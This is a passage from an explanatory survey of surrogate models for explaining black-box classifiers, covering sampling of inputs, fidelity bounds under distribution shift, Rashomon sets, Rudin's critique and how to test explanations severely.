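A low-density record may be unusual but still possible. Burger counted impossible records using five numerical features from the Adult dataset, which contains US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The features were age, education level, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. Each method generated 5,000 records around each of 250 people. A record was impossible if the age, gain or loss was negative, or if the hours were below 0 or above 168.

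Independent noise produced impossible records 72.9% of the time and covariance-preserving noise 73.2% of the time. Resampled records never broke a constraint.

The high rates come mostly from capital gains and losses, which are zero for most people. Symmetric noise makes a value of zero negative half the time. If both values start at zero and the noise is independent, the chance that at least one becomes negative is

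$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

Reducing the noise doesn't help, because even a tiny random change to a zero value makes it negative half the time. With five such features instead of two, the rate would be about 97%. The observed rates are slightly below 75%, probably because some people have gains or losses large enough to stay positive after the noise is added.

Preserving the covariance can't eliminate impossible records. If the noise in the two features has correlation r, the chance that neither becomes negative is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Even a correlation of 0.5 would lower the rate of impossible records only from 75% to 67%, and a negative correlation would raise it.

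An analyst could discard the impossible records. At Burger's rates, this takes about 3.7 draws for each record kept and no extra queries to f. But continuous noise almost never leaves a value at exactly zero, so when the records are generated around a person with no capital gains or losses, almost every remaining record would have both. Hardly any of these records would look like a real person, even though they all satisfy the constraints, because most people in the data have neither a gain nor a loss.

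LIME's own sampler broke the physical constraints in only 0.2% of cases, but on a different set of six features. Four were categorical, such as occupation, and the other two were age and weekly hours. The sampler draws each numerical feature from a bell curve based on the training data, and typical ages and hours are far above zero, so few draws would be negative. If Burger had included capital gains and losses, the same sampler would presumably have produced many negative amounts.

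The records outside the 0.2% weren't all realistic. About 4.5% described people whom the dataset excludes, such as children, and 99.9% contained a fraction where the data have whole numbers. An age of 38.4 probably does little harm, since most classifiers will treat it much like 38. But in Burger's third experiment, which used these six features, an anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's samples and 10% of genuine records.

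### Resampling real records

Burger's resampling method drew records, with replacement, from the 150 training records nearest to the person. This keeps each record's combination of features intact, but 5,000 draws contain at most 150 different inputs. The method also requires a dataset, which an outside auditor may not have. For an unusual person, even the nearest 150 records may not be very similar to theirs.

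*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compared LIME's altered texts and images with real ones, then proposed sampling real neighbours. For each of 717 newsgroup messages, it tested statistically whether the altered copies and the nearest training messages came from the same distribution. With samples of 20, the test rejected this for every message. It also found a difference between f's outputs on the two samples for 72% of the messages, and for nearly all of them with samples of 100. For images, every test found a difference in both the inputs and the outputs.

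These results are less damaging than they look, because LIME's copies are one message with words missing, while the real neighbours are different messages, so the two samples were very unlikely to have the same distribution. A test with more data also detects smaller differences. The difference in f's outputs matters more, because LIME fits its surrogate to a different mix of outputs from the mix f gives for similar real messages.

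### Learned generators

A generative model trained on real records can produce as many new inputs as the analyst wants. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) uses a generator called CTGAN, which has two neural networks trained against each other. One generates records, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. To explain a case x, the method generates records with the same categories as x (the same occupation, for example), discards those that the second network classifies as unrealistic, and fits a linear surrogate to the rest.

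*Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) suggests that image generators such as DALL-E 2 could realistically fill in an image's missing patches, which LIME would leave grey.

Sarpong and Commey point out that the generator is another model whose validity has to be checked. Tests on tabular data suggest that it often isn't valid. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical record, where the maximum haemoglobin level must be at least as high as the minimum. The five generators tested often produced records that broke such rules, and on one dataset more than 95% of each generator's records did.

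*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested five generators on five datasets with a wider range of rules. In 13 of the 25 combinations, more than half of the generated records broke at least one rule. The share of CTGAN's records that did so ranged from 7% on one dataset to 100% on a dataset of house prices, where the other four generators also reached 100%. Discarding bad records failed on the house prices because 24 hours was not long enough to collect 1,000 good ones. Where discarding was possible, it often made the data less useful, and classifiers trained on the remaining records had lower F<sub>1</sub> scores on real data in 17 of 20 comparisons.

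Both papers give the generator a final layer that repairs each record. The 2024 layer goes through the features in a fixed order, computes the range the rules allow for each, and moves any value outside that range to the nearest allowed value. The 2025 version also handles either-or rules, such as one requiring houses in certain postcodes to cost more than $400,000. The repaired records never broke a stated rule. But if the analyst adds the layer only after training, the repaired values pile up at the limits. This is realistic for capital gains, where zero is the usual value, but not for haemoglobin, where it would produce many patients whose maximum haemoglobin equals their minimum.

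### Sampling under stated rules

Existing records may contain too few examples from a small group to explain the classifier's decisions about it. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) describes CLIME, a version of LIME that lets the user specify the inputs with rules written in Boolean logic. A solver then draws combinations of yes-or-no features that satisfy all the rules, each with nearly the same probability.

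The researchers applied CLIME to random forests that predict whether a bank's client will open a term deposit. One rule linked three features, because a client the bank has never contacted cannot have a date or an outcome for the last contact. Average fidelity was 0.90 without rules and 0.89 with them, each measured on its own sample. When the researchers further restricted the inputs to clients without any previous contact, average fidelity rose to 0.98. Some of that increase may have occurred because f varies less within a smaller group.

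The restriction also changed the explanations. Without the rules, the five most common features in explanations for these clients included all three features about previous contact, although those features have the same values for everyone in the group. With the rules, none of the three appeared.

Uniform sampling gives a combination that describes thousands of clients the same weight as one that describes nobody. A rule can also exclude real people, as did another rule for the bank data that required students to be unmarried and younger than 35. A surrogate fitted under that rule would use none of f's predictions for married students.

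### Two bounds for a change of distribution

Suppose an analyst fits g on inputs from Q, and somebody then relies on it for inputs from μ. For any loss between 0 and 1, the total variation distance limits how far the risk can change:

$$|R_\mu(g) - R_Q(g)| \le \mathrm{TV}(\mu, Q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\mu, Q) = \sup_A |\mu(A) - Q(A)|$$

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and Q assign to the same set of inputs. For hard labels, the two risks are μ(A) and Q(A), where A is the set of inputs on which g and f disagree, so the risks differ by at most this distance.

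The other bound uses the largest density ratio, W:

$$R_\mu(g) \le W\,R_Q(g), \qquad W = \sup_x \frac{\mu(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If no input is more than three times as likely under μ as under Q, then no set of errors can be either.

Suppose 5% of the queries describe applicants with low incomes and large debts, but 15% of real applicants are like this, and within each group the inputs are distributed the same way. The total variation distance is then 0.10 and W is 3. If g disagrees with f on 4% of the queries, the first bound limits its disagreement on real applicants to 14% and the density-ratio bound limits it to 12%. The actual rate is 12% if all the disagreements fall in the low-income, large-debt group and about 3.6% if none do.

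Similar bounds are common in domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates a 2010 theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues that adds a term for changes in the correct labels. This term may be large and unknown for a model of loan repayment, since the same applicant is more likely to default in a recession. It is zero for a surrogate as long as f stays the same, because f labels the inputs from both distributions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises earlier theory for assuming that a fixed function determines every label. A deterministic f satisfies this assumption, though it is unrealistic for most real-world outcomes.

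Both bounds allow for the worst case. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the total variation bound over-pessimistic because it lets the errors form any set, even one the models in use could never produce. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, proved a family of bounds whose limit is the density-ratio bound. The other bounds use an average of the ratio, which can be finite when W is infinite. The paper also shows that these bounds are nearly tight, by constructing a μ that puts its extra probability exactly where the two functions disagree.

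W can be very large even when the distributions look similar. If Q and μ are bell curves with the same centre in d independent features, and μ is half as wide in each, the ratio of μ's density to Q's at the centre is 2<sup>d</sup>. That is 4 for two features and about a million for 20. If μ is wider than Q, W is infinite.

Impossible records also weaken the bounds. Real people never have negative capital gains, but about 73% of Burger's noisy records broke a physical constraint. The total variation distance between those records and any distribution of possible ones is therefore at least 0.73 on average, so the bound allows the disagreement to rise by at least 73 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the surrogate is wrong about real people. Shrotri and colleagues discuss the general risk that a classifier behaves differently on artificial inputs, which can make a surrogate fitted to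 them inaccurate on real ones.

An analyst who can draw inputs from μ doesn't need either bound, because they can query f on those inputs and measure the disagreement directly. The bounds are meant for cases where nobody can sample from μ, but then the distance and W are usually unknown too.

### Poor agreement near the explained input

In Burger's first experiment, the surrogates agreed with f least near the inputs they were meant to explain. Burger trained a neural network, f, on two interlocking half-moons of points and chose 50 inputs for which it gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each input, Burger fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 points drawn from a normal distribution centred on the input, with a standard deviation of 1, and tested it on another 4,500 points from the same distribution.

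The table groups the test points by their distance from the explained input. Skill is the fraction by which the surrogate reduces squared disagreement with the classifier, compared with a constant prediction. It is 1 if the surrogate agrees perfectly with the classifier and 0 if it does no better than the constant.

| Distance from the input | Share of samples | Mean squared disagreement | Skill |
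|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall figure is an average that weights each region by its share of samples, so the inner region hardly affects it. At the explained inputs, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Fitting to soft labels instead of hard ones barely changed the squared disagreement.

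The analyst could not have learned from either bound how much worse the surrogate was near the input. If μ is Q restricted to the inner region, the density ratio there is 1/0.043, or about 23, and the bound from it is 23 × 0.054, or about 1.25. This is uninformative because the squared difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. The total variation distance is 0.957, which gives a bound of about 1.01, also above 1. The actual disagreement only doubled. The density-ratio bound would guarantee a squared disagreement of at most 0.05 in the inner region only if the overall figure were about 0.002, roughly 25 times lower than it was.

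Burger chose inputs on the decision boundary, where f changes quickly, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere. But people often want explanations of borderline decisions. An analyst can test the inner region by drawing more points there, or start with a narrower Q. If Q had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, about 39% of the samples would fall in the inner region.

### Simplified Transformers on new kinds of input

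A simplified model can also match the original on familiar inputs but fail on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) on small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained them on strings of balanced brackets, such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict closing brackets, and only those at least ten positions after their opening bracket counted.

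For each position in a string, a Transformer computes lists of numbers that determine how much attention it pays to each earlier position. The lists in these networks had 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention in the second of two layers in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the directions in which the lists varied most across 1,000 training strings.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the lists from the same strings into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster.
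- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the single position with the highest score.

They then compared each simplified network, or proxy, with the original on several test sets. One reused patterns of opening and closing brackets from the training data, but with different bracket types. Others had new patterns, or deeper nesting than in training.

On familiar patterns, a proxy with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original model. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the proxy often differed from it. Proxies made by clustering had the same weakness. Anyone who judged the original by these proxies would have underestimated how well it generalises.

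The proxy with one-hot attention matched the original model on familiar and new patterns but not on deeper nesting. On deeper nesting, the original was right about 75% of the time and the proxy slightly more often, so the proxy's accuracy overstated the original's. A proxy can therefore match the original on one new kind of input but not on another.

The researchers examined the errors to find the cause. The reduced lists kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost some of the detail that distinguishes one depth from another. An eight-dimensional proxy made mistakes similar to the original's at familiar depths, but failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might help, but it might not be enough, because a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little of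 the variation in the lists.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention component at a time, and the resulting proxies matched the original networks less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for predictions that depend on exact details, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. For these, agreement fell to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language. In a further test on translating instructions into commands, the gap was small for longer sequences and absent for new combinations with a familiar word.

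Friedman and colleagues built these proxies from the model's internals and left the rest of each network unchanged, whereas a surrogate fitted by queries is fitted only to the model's outputs. A decision tree fitted that way would have much less in common with the original, so there is little reason to expect it to do better on new kinds of input, but the study did not test one. The two shift bounds would not have given a useful guarantee either, because the test sets with familiar and new patterns share no strings, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the density ratio is infinite.

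### Querying unrealistic inputs on purpose

Burger argues that an analyst may have good reason to query hypothetical inputs, for instance to test robustness. If a clerk can type a negative income into the bank's form, f will probably return a decision, and the bank should know what it is. A surrogate fitted only to valid applications gives no information about that decision.

Unrealistic inputs can also separate features that always occur together, like the two identical features in Janzing and colleagues' example. An auditor who changes one entry in a record, such as the applicant's sex, may create a person who could not exist, but the result is still a fact about f. An input that is unrealistic today may also become common if the bank starts lending to a new group of people.

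A readable surrogate has few splits or coefficients, and if it is fitted to hypothetical inputs, some of them will describe f where no real case lies. For example, most of the tree equivalent to the breast cancer forest described regions without training inputs. Burger advises matching both the fitting and the evaluation distribution to the purpose, and stating when the inputs are hypothetical.

An analyst who wants both kinds of information can draw half the queries from real records and half from an artificial distribution. Every real input is then at least half as likely under Q as under the real distribution, so W is at most 2. If g disagrees with f on 3% of the mixture, it disagrees on at most 6% of real records. The analyst should still report the two halves separately, because 3% could mean 1% on real records and 5% on artificial ones, or the reverse.

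## Why close agreement does not settle the explanation

An analyst can test a surrogate on the right inputs, find that it nearly always agrees with f, and still learn the wrong reason for f's decisions. Surrogates that agree with f equally often can rely on different features.

### A bank with two criteria

Watson and Floridi imagine a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy, in a place where the law bans discrimination by race but not by wealth. The bank turns down Alice, who is black and poor. One possible surrogate approves only wealthy applicants, and another approves only white applicants. The table shows their outputs, along with a uniform population and two invented towns.

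| Group | Bank | Wealth rule | Race rule | Uniform | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, wealthy | approve | approve | approve | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| White, poor | approve | decline | approve | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Black, wealthy | approve | approve | decline | 25% | 30% | 5% |
| Black, poor | decline | decline | decline | 25% | 30% | 35% |

The wealth rule disagrees with the bank only about poor white applicants, and the race rule only about wealthy black applicants. In the uniform population, each disagrees on 25% of applicants. The bank's policy is the same everywhere, but the wealth rule disagrees less often in town A (10% against 30%) and the race rule disagrees less often in town B (5% against 30%). The wealth rule agrees with the bank on every black applicant, so a bank that wanted to hide its use of race could truthfully report perfect agreement for that group.

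In the uniform population, a rule that approves everyone also disagrees with the bank on 25% of applicants, so neither one-feature rule does better than a rule that gives no reason for its decisions.

Two different trees, each with two splits, match the bank exactly. One splits first on race and the other splits first on wealth. Both give Alice the same explanation, that she is black and poor. For an applicant who is white and wealthy, the first tree gives "white" as the whole reason for approval and the second gives "wealthy". Even perfect agreement with the bank therefore does not determine that applicant's explanation.

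Watson and Floridi choose between the two one-feature rules by asking what Alice has to decide. She is thinking of suing, which is worth 5 to her if the bank declined her because of race and −1 if it declined her because of wealth. Not suing is worth 0. She starts out thinking the two reasons equally likely, and gives a probability of 90% to whichever one she hears. The expected value of suing is then

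$$\text{wealth rule: } 0.9(-1) + 0.1(5) = -0.4 \qquad\qquad \text{race rule: } 0.1(-1) + 0.9(5) = 4.4$$

Without any explanation it would have been 2, so she would have sued. After hearing the wealth explanation, she would not. Watson and Floridi prefer the race rule because it is more relevant to her. But in their example Alice treats the two reasons as alternatives, when a change in either feature would have got her the loan. An explanation that named both would have helped her without anyone having to know her plans.

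### Same error, different top feature

In Burger's third experiment, fitted surrogates with nearly the same fidelity also produced different explanations. The classifier was a random forest that predicted income from six census features: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, Burger took the 150 most similar training records, drew 1,500 samples from them, and fitted LIME's weighted linear surrogate to the forest's outputs.

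The reference version used whole records. Other versions shuffled features between the sampled records, which kept the values of each feature but broke the relations between features. Burger tested every surrogate on the 50 real, held-out records closest to the person. The top feature is the one with the largest coefficient, ignoring its sign.

| Samples | Mean squared disagreement nearby | Mean absolute disagreement at the person | Top feature differs from reference |
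|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records (reference) | 0.00642 | 0.043 | – |
| Whole records, drawn again | 0.00642 | 0.044 | 8.0% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.00641 | 0.034 | 16.4% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.00658 | 0.034 | 17.6% |
| All features shuffled | 0.00656 | 0.034 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.01718 | 0.089 | 90.0% |

Shuffling all the features changed the top feature for 51 of the 250 people, while the squared disagreement stayed near 0.0065. Drawing a second sample changed the top feature for 20 people, so sampling noise may explain a good part of the 51. Shuffling also moved the coefficients about three times as far as drawing a second sample did. Some of the changes in top feature may be trivial, because two features with nearly equal coefficients can swap places after a small change.

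Fidelity gives no reason to reject the shuffled surrogates, since they were slightly closer to the forest at the person being explained. Burger's explanation is that when f has interactions or curves, linear surrogates can describe different aspects of it. Overlapping features probably contribute too. For example, every husband in the census data is married, so weight can shift between relationship and marital status with little effect on a surrogate's outputs for real people.

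The different rankings behind the 90% figure for LIME's own sampler may come partly from a worse fit, because its squared disagreement was also 2.7 times as high. This sampler also differs from the others in several ways at once, since it draws from the statistics of the whole training set instead of from similar people.

A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform almost equally well, usually classifiers trained on the same outcomes. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines it as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which almost equally accurate models assigned attributions of opposite sign to the same feature, with no way to predict when this would happen. A bank that retrained f could therefore get equally accurate decisions for different reasons, in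 which case a surrogate that described the old f perfectly would be out of date.

### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers often study a language model whose internals are public, hoping to learn about one whose internals are secret. The open model is a surrogate in a looser sense than usual, because nobody has fitted it to the closed model's outputs and it is far too complicated to read. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this approach works.

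For a yes-or-no question x, they summarised a model's answer by its log-odds, and the influence of a sentence by the change in the log-odds when they deleted it:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) \qquad\qquad \Delta\ell = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without the sentence})$$

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the log-odds of "yes" are about 1.39. If deleting a sentence makes both probabilities 0.5, the log-odds fall to 0, so the sentence has an attribution of about 1.39.

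The study compares pairs of models at four levels:

1. Prediction fidelity is how well one model's log-odds predict the other's across many questions.
2. Attribution fidelity is the same comparison for the attributions.
3. Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside the two models, such as how far a deletion moves their internal representations and which words they attend to.
4. Cross-level fidelity is how well one model's internals predict the other's attributions.

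The first two need only the probabilities of the most likely answers, which some providers return. The score is r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers accounted for by a straight-line fit to the other model's numbers. On tasks with more than two answers, Chlenski and colleagues used a similar measure, the RV coefficient, whose values are not comparable with r².

The tests covered eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models return no probabilities. The table gives the median over all pairs of models.

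| Task | Score | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage), deleting sentences | r² | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | r² | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande (choosing the word that fits a gap) | r² | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI (does one text follow from another?), three rounds | RV | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 |
| RACE (multiple-choice reading questions) | RV | 0.791 | 0.334 |

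Across all tasks, prediction fidelity was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons. Two models can therefore agree fairly well on the answers but much less on which parts of the text matter.

Part of this gap comes from pooling the questions. Models tend to have high log-odds when the right answer is "yes" and low log-odds when it is "no", and a line through these two clusters can fit well even if the models agree little within each. Among BoolQ questions whose answer is "yes", median fidelity was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions, and among those whose answer is "no" it was 0.407 and 0.429. When both models were right, attribution fidelity was clearly higher than prediction fidelity (0.559 against 0.214 for "yes"), though choosing only those cases also narrows the range of the log-odds. Attribution fidelity still stayed far below the 0.913 or more that measurement noise would have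 allowed, and prediction fidelity was a poor guide to it.

Similar internals were no more useful for predicting attributions. On BoolQ, the models' average attention patterns agreed with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention barely predicted another's attributions (0.002).

An open model can still be useful for some questions. On the third of questions where a single sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B had an 82% success rate at picking out the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. A simple method based on shared words had a 63% success rate, and chance was 29%. On the other two-thirds of the questions, Qwen's success rate was 47%. Picking the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not help.

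### Unfaithful or redundant

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that people should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Rudin reasons that a surrogate that agreed with f everywhere would make f unnecessary, and that any other surrogate is wrong about f somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with f 90% of the time, then by Rudin's reasoning a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the reader cannot know whether to trust a given one.

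The first half of the dilemma assumes that an exact surrogate is readable and that the person who has it can replace f. The trees equivalent to the breast cancer forest were far too large to read, and an auditor outside the bank cannot replace f. A local surrogate can also match f exactly within a stated region without being a substitute for f elsewhere.

Part of Rudin's objection is weaker if the analyst can query f, because they can submit the applicant's record to both models and discard the explanation if the labels differ. The more serious part is that matching labels don't show that the reason is right. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, and never uses race. Because both features are correlated with race, a surrogate that does use race could reproduce most of the predictions. Its explanation would then falsely attribute the model's prediction of an arrest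 to the defendant being black.

Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS appears to be non-linear. If its scores follow a curve in age and the surrogate allows only a straight line, the surrogate can attribute some of the gap between the curve and the line to race, because the racial groups differ in age. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

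### Whether a readable model would do as well

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. Under a weaker proposal, organisations would have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The effect of either rule would depend on how often equally accurate readable models exist.

Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tabular data with meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This comparison is weaker evidence, though, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys instead of training it with a learning algorithm. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models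 predicted defaults just as well. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* also argues that newer readable designs have largely removed the trade-off between accuracy and readability in lending.

Results are less favourable on Craven and Shavlik's heart disease data, where the tree grown from the true outcomes was much less accurate than the neural network. Rudin would probably blame the greedy algorithm that grew the tree. The tree extracted from the network was nearly as accurate as the network, so fitting a surrogate may be a way to find a readable model worth deploying.

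Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that if the data allow a large and varied Rashomon set of accurate models, it probably contains a simple one. Watson and Floridi reply that nothing guarantees this, and cite the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no algorithm does best on every problem. Their reply is fair but limited, because Rudin claims only that accurate readable models often exist, and we can't infer anything about lending or bail in particular from the theorem.

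The more practical objection is that some problems seem to need opaque models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that readable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives the best outcomes on average. Language is a clear example because nobody has a decision tree that can do what a large language model does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a compromise in which the network must express every output through a set of concepts fixed before training.

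Watson and Floridi also reply that a company can keep a readable model secret as easily as an opaque one. Rudin accepts that COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. Until the law forces disclosure, outsiders have to treat both kinds of model as black boxes.

### Understanding through a false model

Some philosophers accept that surrogates are false but argue that they can still be useful. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that scientists learn from models they have deliberately made inaccurate. A surrogate could likewise help us understand f without having perfect fidelity or using an algorithm like f's.

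In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez compares small trees and rule lists to toy models such as the ideal gas, whose molecules are infinitely small and never collide. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can add the missing detail to a simplified model when they have better methods, but an analyst who added all the missing detail to a surrogate would end up with the black box f again. Other scientific idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference, but Páez argues that we cannot say this of surrogates because many equally good ones use different features.

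Páez therefore judges a surrogate by what people can do with it. On this view, someone understands f if they can say what f would return in changed circumstances and can use that knowledge. The surrogate must approximate f reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can interpret it. Researchers often skip the user studies. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 included them. Philosophers called quasi-factivists reject this approach because they think genuine understanding requires a mostly true account.

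Whether the wealth rule meets Páez's standard depends on the question. Using the rule, Alice would correctly predict that the bank would lend to her if she were wealthy, but wrongly predict that it would still refuse her if she were white. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, for example at high pressure, but the wealth rule comes with no such information. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also defends idealisation in explanations of black boxes, but seeks to distinguish it from deception. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, the abstract of a 2022 talk, defends LIME on the ground that it removes unimportant features and highlights the ones that matter. This defence works only if the removed features are unimportant, which has to be checked.

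### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test is severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. A test has two error rates, the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one, and few explanation methods come with an estimate of either.

A claim about fidelity is the easiest to test. Suppose a bank says that its surrogate disagrees with f on at most 5% of applicants, and a regulator wants to catch surrogates that disagree on 10% or more. If the regulator checks 20 fresh applicants and allows up to two disagreements, a surrogate with a true disagreement rate of 10% will pass 68% of the time. If the regulator checks 300 and allows up to 21, that surrogate will pass only about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% will fail about 5% of the time.

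A larger sample does not make a test more severe if the claim cannot fail on any of its inputs. The wealth rule would pass a test on a million black applicants. To test the claim that race played no part, the regulator has to change the race on each record, leave everything else alone, and see whether f's answer changes. For Alice, one query is enough to refute the claim. In the uniform population, changing race would change the bank's answer for half of all applicants, so testing five at random would expose the policy 97% of the time. If race affected only 2% of decisions, the regulator would need to test about 150 applicants for a 95% chance of finding an affected decision. This method detects only the direct use of race, so an f that used postcode as a stand-in would pass.

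Supporting a claim that one feature matters most requires repeated fitting. The analyst can redraw the samples and change the sampler in ways that seem equally reasonable, then name a top feature only if it ranks first in, say, 95% of the fits. In Burger's experiment, redrawing alone would have missed many of the changes that shuffling produced. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because every fit may share the same fault.

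To measure an explanation method's error rates, researchers need classifiers whose workings they already know. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a suitable standard: explanations should differ when two models make similar predictions for different reasons, and match when the models work in the same way. Researchers could build many pairs of lending models that agree on real applicants. In some pairs both models would work in the same way, and in others only one model would use race. One error rate is the share of differing pairs that the method fails to tell apart, and the other is the share of identical pairs that it wrongly separates.

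Those rates would apply only to classifiers like the ones tested. An owner who knows the method may also design f to defeat it, and Páez cites work from 2020 showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to such attacks. A regulator should therefore use queries that the owner cannot distinguish from ordinary applications.
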